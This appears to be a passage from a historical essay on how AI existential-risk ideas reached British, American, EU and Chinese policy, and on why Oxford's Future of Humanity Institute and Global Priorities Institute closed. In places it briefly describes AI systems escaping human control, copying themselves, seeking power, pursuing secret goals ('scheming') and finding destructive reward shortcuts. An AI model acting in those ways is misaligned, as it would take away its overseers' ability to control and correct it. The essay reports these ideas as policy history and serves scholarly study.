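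Most researchers took seriously both extinction and the harms that AI does now. When Grace's team asked which dangers deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, 86% chose the spread of false information, 73% chose dictators using AI to control their populations, and 71% chose growing inequality. The same respondents gave extinction a median chance of 5% or 10%. The split between safety and ethics is much clearer in co-authorship than in AI researchers' stated concerns.

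## What government documents show

Officials can take up an idea by citing a text, asking its author for evidence, or hiring someone from the author's circle. Each leaves a record, but officials can still leave out the idea itself. In 2021, for example, the British prime minister quoted FHI's Toby Ord to the United Nations in a speech about climate change rather than AI.

### Texts that officials cited

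FHI's ideas appeared in a British government publication in 2014. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report that year was about innovation and risk, and its volume of evidence included a chapter from Oxford, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014). Its definition of existential risk was much like Bostrom's from 2002, but it referred to the loss of humanity's "desirable future development" and did not mention posthumans. According to a notice in the volume, the contributors' views are not government policy.

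Much of the chapter's argument does not depend on AI. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2000, or about 1.8%, so the natural risk is probably lower than 1 in 500. Beckstead and Ord repeated the calculation for *Homo erectus*, which lasted about 18,000 centuries, using a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, and got an answer below 2%. The correct figure is about 2.7%, which hardly affects the argument. Powerful new technologies have no such safety record, and President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

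On AI, Beckstead and Ord were cautious. They used Müller and Bostrom's survey, but only the 29 replies from the most cited authors, who were much less worried than the conference groups. They gave four reasons not to take the figures at face value, including the low response rate and the poor record of AI predictions. They mistakenly described the 8% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome as the median respondent's answer, when it was an average. They contrasted the survey with a 2009 panel of about 20 leading researchers, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had convened. The panel reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. Beckstead and Ord complained that it had invited none of the worried researchers and had not explained its reasons. They concluded that nobody could rule the danger out, so the government should watch for it.

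In the chapter, Beckstead and Ord warned that AI "could give a single country a decisive strategic advantage", a phrase that hints at what officials would later do with the idea. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term for a project or machine far enough ahead to dominate the world. A country with such an advantage is a more familiar problem for governments, which already have defence ministries to deal with it.

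In 2016 the White House asked the public for advice on AI. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces parts of several replies. Bostrom recommended four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to interrupt a learning machine and how to stop it from finding destructive shortcuts to its reward. A respondent from Boeing thought artificial general intelligence had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". The AAAI's Stephen Smith wrote that most AI researchers doubted Bostrom's superintelligence, but he still wanted the government to fund a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering".

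The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016) describes an intelligence explosion that leaves people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". Officials concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems, and pay for some long-term research.

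The White House expected work on present risks to help with future ones. Yudkowsky had argued the opposite to Goertzel in 2000, saying that safeguards should be designed for a sudden change because they would also work in a slow one. Who was right depends on whether methods that work on weak systems keep working on strong ones, and Critch and Krueger later warned that some would not.

The report also discusses *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, cites a MIRI paper on failed predictions, and uses a survey that is apparently Müller and Bostrom's. These three references could be counted as successes for the field, but the report rejected the field's main claim. MIRI itself called the result "very promising". President Obama told *Wired* that it was prudent to look out for signs of general intelligence, but that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers.

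### What became of the experts' evidence

On 7 October 2015 Bostrom and Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, briefed diplomats at a side event at the UN's headquarters in New York. Georgia organised the event, which was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, with the UN's crime and justice research institute, UNICRI. About 130 people attended. Sandberg mistakenly describes the briefing as an invitation to address the General Assembly.

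Accounts of the event differ. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) leads with Bostrom's warning. The organisers' account, UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), does not name him or mention superintelligence. It presents AI mainly as something terrorists might misuse, for instance by using autonomous machines to deliver dangerous materials.

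The briefing may still have had some effect. A year later UNICRI (2016), an institute that studies crime, was promoting its own centre on AI and robotics, and its slides listed the discussion with Bostrom and Tegmark among its activities. UNICRI's account of another meeting records a view that artificial superintelligence may pose risks "of an existential nature", after a longer discussion of criminals and terrorists.

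British MPs treated FHI's evidence in a similar way. On 24 May 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. The chair had just tried to draw members back from the "apocalyptic abyss" of a conversation about *The Terminator*. Cotton-Barratt reported that the average expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050. He advised MPs to leave the long-term questions open for now and write rules that would still work if AI became far more capable. He admitted that for most technologies it would be too early to do the safety research, since it is easier to study something that exists, but he thought AI was an exception because its effects could be so extreme.

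That October the Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* cited Cotton-Barratt on medical privacy, Britain's lead in studying AI's implications, and the difficulty of explaining how a program had beaten the best human player of the board game Go. The committee's list of key ethical issues included testing, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety, but not extinction.

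FHI, CSER and two allied groups had also proposed a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. The committee recommended a standing commission on AI, with members from law, social science, industry and the public. The commission's remit was much wider than the danger that most concerned the people at FHI.

### Ord, the pandemic and Boris Johnson

Covid-19 made ministers more willing to listen to the field, because they had just seen what an unlikely disaster could do. In *Three lines of defence*, evidence submitted to a House of Lords committee, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about one in six. He put the chance of one from unaligned AI at one in ten, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. He said these were rough personal estimates.

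Ord proposed putting a senior national security official in charge of extreme risks, creating eight small units in government departments, and setting up an independent institute to check their work. The plan would cost £8.26 million a year. Although AI accounted for more than half of the total risk he estimated, its unit would have three staff and cost £260,000, about half as much as the unit for biological threats. It would follow AI's progress, support safety research and bring in technical experts.

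Ord also told the committee that philanthropists might pay for part of the plan, perhaps £5 million, and that about 20 suitable experts were interested in leading or staffing the new bodies. FHI was therefore offering the government help with funding and staffing as well as an argument for the plan. Ord made this offer openly, in evidence that Parliament published.

In June 2021, Ord and Mercer led a larger group in writing *Future Proof* (2021), which made the case to a wider audience for preparing for extreme risks. Angus Mercer had been a government policy adviser, and Ord had already advised the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office. According to Sandberg, the Paymaster General mentioned the report favourably in a speech. Responding to plans for a national resilience strategy, researchers at CSER welcomed the government's recognition that catastrophic and existential risks were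 "a separate category". This suggests that officials had adopted some of the vocabulary, although the researchers who praised them for it had been asking them to do so.

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2021, Boris Johnson compared humanity to a reckless teenager and quoted Ord's remark that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". He applied the remark to climate change, using Ord's picture of a young species with a long future but not Ord's ranking of the dangers.

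On the same day, his government published its *National AI Strategy*, which was mostly about investment, skills and growth. In one sentence, the government committed to taking seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". "Non-aligned" is a technical term from safety research, and officials used it fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

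Two months after that release, FHI's Michael Cohen told the same Commons committee that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". In August 2023 the committee published an interim report on AI governance that listed twelve challenges, beginning with bias and ending with the "existential challenge". The MPs wrote that if AI might be a major threat to human life, governance had to protect national security. The committee had also heard from FHI in 2016, but it listed extinction as a challenge only after ChatGPT came out.

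In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, largely to help Britain compete by building and using its own large models. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chose Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth was an investor who had recently warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI". The taskforce turned to testing the most advanced models for dangers, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

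The change also followed pressure from companies. On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of the meeting mentions "existential threats". All three signed the one-sentence extinction statement, which came out six days later. In September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's warning to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues point out. She used it to argue for a global panel of experts on AI, like the one on climate change.

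Sunak's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It does not mention extinction, superintelligence or future generations. It singles out dangers in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and also calls for work on fairness, bias and privacy.

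During the summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, challenged its emphasis by asking whether an abusive partner's threat to publish faked explicit photographs was "not existential" for the woman threatened. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, uses the episode to argue that "safety" lets groups work together without agreeing on what it means. An executive order that President Biden signed the same week applied "safety" to civil rights, jobs, biological weapons and foreign access to powerful models. Wang worked from public texts, so the negotiators' reasons remain uncertain, but a vague word would have made it easier for 28 countries to agree.

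### From safety to security

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review under Yoshua Bengio. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. The first report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control appears under malfunctions, alongside bias and unreliable products, and the contributors disagreed widely about how likely it was. Systemic risks include lost jobs, pollution and the dominance of a few companies. The review covered both present and future harms, which many researchers had treated separately.

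The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines "systemic risk" as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely, harming health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

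In 2003, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one rule specific enough for a government to enforce. The EU's threshold is that specific, whether or not it makes a good outcome more likely.

The Act's explanatory text repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists models that copy themselves or train other models, a worry that readers of SL4 would have recognised. But it also lists weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and disinformation, and its largest example of a chain reaction of harm affects an entire city.

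The language has influenced enforcement too. According to Bareis and colleagues, the Commission appointed Bengio in 2024 to lead one of the groups drafting a code of practice for developers. The finished code requires companies that sign it to assess four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Researchers who worry about present harms also helped to shape the Act, according to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), which describes it as a law about present harms rather than speculative ones. That description fits the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which concentrated on uses such as hiring and policing and had no chapter on general-purpose models. It fits the later rules on systemic risk less well. The paper compares one manifesto from each of three camps, which is good evidence of what the camps wanted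 but not of what the negotiators read.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government emphasised weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change. He was right in one respect, because that summer the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which is among the research most closely tied to Bostrom's argument.

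The American government changed direction more sharply. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in July the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

Vance's speech was hostile to the cause of reducing existential risk. This counts against the claim by Bareis and colleagues that his ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. Thiel was an early donor to MIRI, but Oldenburg and Papyshev chose Andreessen's manifesto to represent the camp that wants AI to go faster. The speech is better evidence of Vance's position than his ties to either investor.

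In 2026 the US government adopted the field's most distinctive word but used it so broadly that it lost its original meaning. On 29 September President Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they meant AI of any kind, so the term covers even a program that sorts mail. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changed the term but not the legal definition. Searching official papers for "superintelligence" will now return many results unrelated to Bostrom's work.

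Under the Accord, six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

### People who moved into government

Jade Leung moved from FHI to the centre of British AI policy in about eight years. She was with FHI's new governance programme in 2017, according to Sandberg's history. She helped write its proposal for a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to share extraordinary profits widely, and co-wrote *Future Proof* with ten others. She then worked on governance at OpenAI and joined the British taskforce in autumn 2023. She became the AI Safety Institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, the prime minister's adviser on AI.

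Her career is good evidence that FHI trained people whom governments later wanted, but weaker evidence that she brought the mailing lists' framing with her. Her FHI proposals dealt with profits and institutions, which were closer to Hibbard's concerns than Yudkowsky's. She also arrived from OpenAI, and a government that wanted to test advanced models had an obvious reason to hire someone who knew how a company built them.

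Other appointments give mixed evidence. David Krueger, who had argued for the term "existential safety", helped the British taskforce plan its research. Paul Christiano, who also worried about extinction, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. But the taskforce also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who was best known for work on algorithmic bias. Sandberg adds that several junior FHI researchers were seconded to government, but does not record what they wrote there.

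In the most disputed arrangement, outside donors pay for staff in government offices. Brendan Bordelon described it in the October 2023 Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which received money from Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, some of whom worked on AI policy. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic.

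Critics in the article argued that the fellows drew attention away from present harms, such as discrimination. They also feared that strict licensing of advanced models, which some people in the network favoured, would protect the leading companies from competition. Horizon responded that it takes no positions on policy and does not direct its fellows' work.

Congress has few technical staff of its own and has long hosted paid fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists there since 1973. TechCongress, a more recent programme, places technologists, and Ord suggested a British equivalent in his evidence to Parliament. Horizon differed because one large funder had a strong view about which AI risks mattered most, and a fellow could share that view without instructions from the funder.

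Public evidence shows who paid the fellows and where some of them worked. To show that they changed a law, someone would need to compare drafts from before and after they arrived. The results in Congress do not suggest that the fellows took over AI policy. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published an AI policy roadmap that most prominently called for at least $32 billion a year for research and innovation, and Congress has not passed a licensing law.

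A group's role in policy can be easier to trace when the group declares it openly. According to Bareis and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety, a campaigning group, helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers test large models and accept liability for some disasters. Wang contrasts the bill's focus on mass casualties with the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, in which discrimination counted as a safety issue. The center's priorities did reach the text of the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

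### Which wording survived

| Document | Danger | Most serious harm | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead and Ord, 2014 | Catastrophe from advanced AI, or one country's decisive advantage | Extinction, or the loss of humanity's potential | Research and monitoring |
| White House, 2016 | An intelligence explosion, which the officials set aside | Extinction | Work on present risks |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Misuse, and AI that escapes control | Catastrophic harm | Testing and international cooperation |
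| EU AI Act, 2024 | Misuse, loss of control, bias and disinformation | Harm to society as a whole | Legal duties for developers |
| AI Security Institute's relaunch, 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Harm to national security | Government testing |

Of the early ideas about AI risk, the goal-directed agent has survived best in government documents, where it is called "loss of control". Officials usually list it beside human misuse, which they describe in more detail and already have agencies to deal with. They seldom explain why an AI system would try to escape control, so the original argument is mostly missing even where they repeat its conclusion.

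The argument based on the immense number of future lives has almost disappeared from government documents. Beckstead and Ord mentioned future generations only to explain why politicians neglect them, and the later documents in the table do not use the argument. The idea of sudden change in AI has also become less prominent. The White House described machines that "quickly race far ahead" but then planned for decades of gradual progress.

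Technical work is still a large part of the remedy, but governments have added laws, inspectors and treaties, which few people on the SL4 mailing list wanted. Official documents have varied in whether they treat present harms alongside existential risk. The Bletchley Declaration and the EU's AI Act cover both bias and loss of control. Britain separated the two again in 2025, when it told its AI Security Institute not to work on bias. The government's wish to sound tough on security explains that decision better than anything in the archives of the Extropians list.

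### Did ChatGPT move governments?

The amounts of money suggest that ChatGPT made a difference. Ord asked for £260,000 a year for an AI unit in 2021, and two years later the taskforce got £100 million. FHI had already made the argument to British officials several times, but now ministers and voters could talk to a chatbot themselves. The EU's systemic-risk rules also took their final form in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

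But ChatGPT's release did not determine which risks governments would focus on. China's government had seen the same technology, and its 2023 rules for generative AI required companies to uphold "core socialist values", which mainly reflected a concern about what chatbots might say. British ministers suddenly needed experts and found them at Oxford, Cambridge and the AI companies. Many of these experts already had a name for the problem. ChatGPT probably explains the timing and size of the response, and the existing network helps explain why Britain's response focused on advanced models escaping control.

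The contrast with China did not last. In September 2024, ten months after China joined the Bletchley Declaration, a Chinese standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Its list of long-term risks includes an AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. This closely resembles Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence, except that his argument does not require self-awareness.

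## Why two Oxford institutes closed

Oxford closed Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which belonged to the same faculty, closed at the end of July 2025. FHI's troubles were mostly administrative and began well before its scandals, so it is unlikely that Oxford closed it because the university had considered and rejected the idea of AI existential risk. For GPI, there is very little evidence either way.

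### Friction with the faculty

Ó hÉigeartaigh says that when he joined FHI in 2011, its staff considered the philosophy faculty's head administrator a petty tyrant. He began meeting the administrator once a month and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted, though it sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring. FHI's failure to follow these procedures had been making extra work for the faculty. The administrator later came in on Easter Monday to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

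This goodwill did not last. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book, Ough (2025) reports that the university criticised FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. He adds in his magazine article that FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

FHI's staff had complaints too, and joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Carrick Flynn, a former staff member, wrote online that the number came from a real case. After the funder and the university had both approved a small grant, Flynn still needed 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account.

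Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. In 2019, FHI staff brainstormed threats to their institute, and many suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. FHI was then close to its largest size and had more money than ever. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

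### From the hiring freeze to the closure

In late 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring staff or raising money. According to *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, an online post written after the email scandal, the hiring ban was to last until FHI had solved its administrative problems. Former staff say that GPI, in the same faculty, went on recruiting, which suggests that the ban was not part of the cutbacks many universities made during the pandemic. FHI also had enough money, as it still held much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant.

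The freeze did unusual damage because FHI relied on short contracts. Most lasted two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that FHI offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. At that rate, an institute of 40 people that couldn't hire would have only 12 left once the original contracts ran out. FHI's actual decline was less regular, because the faculty sometimes allowed exceptions and some people left early. Sandberg defends the short contracts because they let FHI take chances on unusual people in a university where it was almost impossible to fire anyone, but the system worked only while FHI could keep hiring.

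The restrictions also affected research. Jan Kulveit had led a forecasting project at FHI during the first wave of Covid-19 and wanted to extend it worldwide to warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for the expansion, but it never happened. Oxford would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for software engineers outside the university.

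Meanwhile, the faculty was claiming credit for FHI's work on AI. British universities periodically submit examples of their research's wider impact for assessment, and the results influence their public funding. For the 2021 exercise, Oxford's philosophers submitted *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, which names Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and six of their colleagues and covers research up to the end of 2020. The faculty probably would not have chosen this example if it had been embarrassed by the subject.

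FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the approach was badly received. Ough does not date it, but mentions it between the passages on the freeze and on the summer of 2021. The faculty may well have felt that FHI was using a rich donor to go over its head.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He wrote a letter to Bostrom and shared it with staff and some of the institute's allies. In it he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. Bostrom called it "a bit of a facepalm" and said it had set FHI back by about a year.

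The governance programme left Oxford the same year and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. It went on studying the same subject, so its departure is better evidence about Oxford's rules than about the merits of AI governance.

By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. Tanya Singh, a senior administrator who had sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that month, and the faculty lent FHI a part-timer who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year. Some staff spent the summer travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large donations, but his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November.

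On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was 23. The critic Émile Torres had found it in the archive, and Bostrom had learned that someone was about to publish it. He had written the email during a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. In it he made a crude, racist claim about Black people's intelligence, said he thought it was true, and used a racial slur to show how others would hear the claim.

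Bostrom posted the email with a statement, *Apology for an Old Email*, in which he completely rejected what he had written. He said he had also apologised within 24 hours of sending it in 1996. He condemned the unequal access to education, food and health care that can cause differences in ability, but deferred to people with more expertise on whether genes also contribute. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and a former colleague called it "insensitive".

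Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported that the university was investigating and had condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". A student in the department told the paper that the email had "tainted" her time at Oxford. The university suspended Bostrom, FHI's director, and barred him from contacting colleagues. His staff wanted to know what would happen to FHI, but according to Ough, the university refused to discuss it with them, saying it was a matter for the director.

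The inquiry ended on 10 August 2023, and Bostrom returned to work. According to a passage he reproduces on his website, the university told him that it did not consider him a racist or believe that he held racist views, and that it thought his apology was sincere.

To save FHI, senior staff had considered handing its management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university. They suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the proposed move to physics, though Ough gives no evidence of this. Late in 2023 the philosophy faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The following March, a university IT worker told one researcher, Lewis Hammond, that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Sandberg's final report, which included complaints about the faculty, reached Oxford's research archive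 on 12 April, four days before FHI closed.

### Bureaucracy, management or reputation

In a short statement printed by the Oxford Times, an Oxford spokesperson said the university regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had then decided to close FHI. The spokesperson recognised FHI's "important contribution" and said that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work, but did not explain what was wrong with the old structure. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and that the email had played no part in the decision. According to Ough, Oxford has not contradicted him.

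FHI's defenders blame the faculty. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and Flynn says that Oxford killed it. The dates partly support them, because most of the departures came after the freeze. But the same faculty let GPI hire, so slow procedures alone cannot explain why it singled out FHI.

Cotton-Barratt and Ó hÉigeartaigh put more of the blame on FHI's management. Ough quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that, during his years there in the early 2010s, FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Both men admired the institute and had worked hard for it, so they had little reason to invent the problem. Sandberg accepts part of the criticism. He says FHI put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how others would receive its messages, and kept its informal structure too long as it grew.

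Relations improved when FHI changed its own behaviour through Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings, which suggests that better management could have helped. But this is one case, described by the person credited with the improvement, and it involved a different administrator nine years before the freeze.

Critics and journalists drew attention to FHI's reputation. The scandal over the email reached far beyond Oxford because of Bostrom's prominence, and The Daily Beast called him one of the world's most celebrated philosophers when it covered the story. But the freeze began in 2020, so neither FTX's collapse in November 2022 nor the email's publication two months later can have caused it. Both events also came after the governance group had left and staff numbers had fallen sharply. One participant in the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday* recalls advising a review of FHI's place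 in Oxford before the email came out, when relations were "already highly dysfunctional".

The scandals could still have affected the faculty's final decision in late 2023 on whether to repair FHI or let it close. By then, anyone at Oxford who wanted to save FHI would have had to defend its director and its ties to effective altruism as well as its administration. The university's denial, as reported by Bostrom, concerns only the email.

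A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that Oxford had a "weird beef" with effective altruism. This probably did not cause the freeze, because the faculty did not freeze GPI, which existed to study how to do the most good.

Poor relations between a rule-bound faculty and a badly managed institute are therefore the most likely cause of FHI's decline, and the scandals at most contributed to its closure. At a pub gathering after FHI closed, Toby Ord called its end "over-determined". But most of the detailed accounts come from people who worked at FHI. The faculty's papers on the freeze, or the review's findings, would show what the faculty had asked FHI to change and whether FHI had tried.

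### GPI and CSER

GPI closed in July 2025, though it had seemed much less likely to close than FHI. Ough's book, published that year, describes GPI as still open, and as less "zany" and more "academically legible" than FHI.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI*, its staff published in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. It also held 20 academic workshops and ran a training programme for young economists, who went on to Stanford, Chicago, MIT and other universities. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its first director. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt wrote that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves and hoped to build on what GPI had achieved.

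The institute gives the date of its closure but no reason, and neither GPI nor Oxford appears to have published one elsewhere. The cause could have been a lack of money, a change in donors' priorities, the departure of important staff or a decision by the faculty. Whatever the cause, publishing in respected journals seems not to have been enough to keep the institute open.

| | FHI | GPI | CSER |
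|---|---|---|---|
| University | Oxford, philosophy faculty | Oxford, philosophy faculty | Cambridge, Institute for Technology and Humanity |
| Recruitment after 2020 | Mostly frozen | Continued for some time | New director in 2023 |
| Outcome | Closed April 2024 | Closed July 2025 | Open in 2026 |
| Public reason for closing | A review of research structures | None | Not applicable |

CSER studies many of the same dangers and has survived. Two of its founders were already senior figures in British academic life, and its board was made up of professors, mostly from other fields. The founders and board probably gave the centre defenders inside Cambridge, but they also left Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran it in its early years, much less freedom than Bostrom had in Oxford. Bostrom protected his independence so well that FHI had few allies in the faculty when it needed support. CSER also had a different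 university, different funders and a wider range of subjects, so nobody can say which difference saved it.

Universities close interdisciplinary institutes for reasons unrelated to AI. Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026) reports that University College London decided to close a centre for the arts and humanities because it was no longer financially sustainable. Such institutes can be easy to cut because the teaching departments can continue without them.

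### Had Oxford rejected the idea?

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same philosophy faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI that helps people flourish. Ord also continued to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, so the university had clearly not decided that AI's long-term future was an unsuitable subject. The new lab did, however, have entirely new staff and put more emphasis on classical philosophy. The faculty may have preferred a less alarming description of AI, but there is no evidence that this was why it closed FHI.

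Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The examples he gave Ough were about rules, procedures and slow hiring rather than pressure to hold conventional opinions. He said the faculty was used to replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another 40 years later, whereas FHI's plans kept changing.

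Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of its research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. She thought it was a mistake to treat AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers instead of studying the institutions that produce all of them. FHI usually replied that such work was valid but unlikely to bring quick results, especially from a small institute. Nobody has shown that the faculty agreed with Cremer, or that it considered the question when it decided to close FHI.

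The closures suggest that the field had little need of Oxford by then. FHI lost most of its staff after 2020, while governments and AI companies were hiring people to work on the risks it had studied. The closures also came too late to explain where the framing came from, since Bostrom had set out its main features by 2014, ten years before FHI shut.

The 1996 email dates from the mailing-list period and shows that Bostrom, who later directed FHI, enjoyed making deliberately offensive statements on the Extropians list and held a racist belief about intelligence. Torres and other critics see the email and his apology for it as evidence that a form of eugenics motivates longtermism. In the apology, Bostrom denied supporting eugenics in the usual sense of the word, but favoured letting parents make many genetic choices, including some that would enhance their children. Anyone studying the movement's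 history should take this seriously, but no step in the argument that a superintelligence might pursue the wrong goal depends on a claim about race or about differences in ability between people.

### Where the work went

Most of FHI's former staff stayed in the field. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI, and Sandberg joined the Mimir Center, an independent research institute in Stockholm. Bostrom became principal researcher at a new organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Ough also writes that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, who had worked at GPI, are at Forethought, an Oxford charity with no formal tie to the university. Other former staff work for AI companies, think tanks and governments.

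These moves were part of a wider shift away from universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, examines what the field gained and lost. It also questions the influence of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is Transformer's main funder.

Some reasons for leaving were practical. In 2025, companies needed more than 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading model, far more than any university lab had. The average doctoral student in computer science earned about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Even the quickest conferences took about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time for someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years. Peer review was also working poorly, as some overworked reviewers were having ChatGPT do their reviews.

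Researchers who moved to companies got better access to advanced models but less freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. People began to avoid projects they might not be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to get approval for a claim about AI's benefits than one about its dangers. This is strong evidence that OpenAI influenced what the public heard, though it comes from anonymous former staff of a single company.

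Charities face less commercial pressure, but many depend on the same few donors. Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Many of the researchers also know each other socially and discuss their work on LessWrong or its stricter offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Discussion there is often quick and detailed, but most participants already accept the basic concern.

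Transformer quotes a paper comparing research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language. The paper warns that people worried about rogue AI may be too quick to see scheming in ambiguous behaviour, as some of the ape researchers were to see language. The scheming studies may still be right, but the researchers would be more likely to find any mistakes if sceptics checked the work before it spread.

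Some institutes avoid outside scrutiny while they are still part of a university, so leaving one does not always reduce it. FHI's staff already felt less need to publish in journals, and at the 2019 brainstorming session someone warned that too much of the research stayed in private documents. That warning got 10 votes, compared with 15 for the most popular suggestion. FHI's closure therefore probably removed less outside scrutiny than being part of Oxford would suggest.

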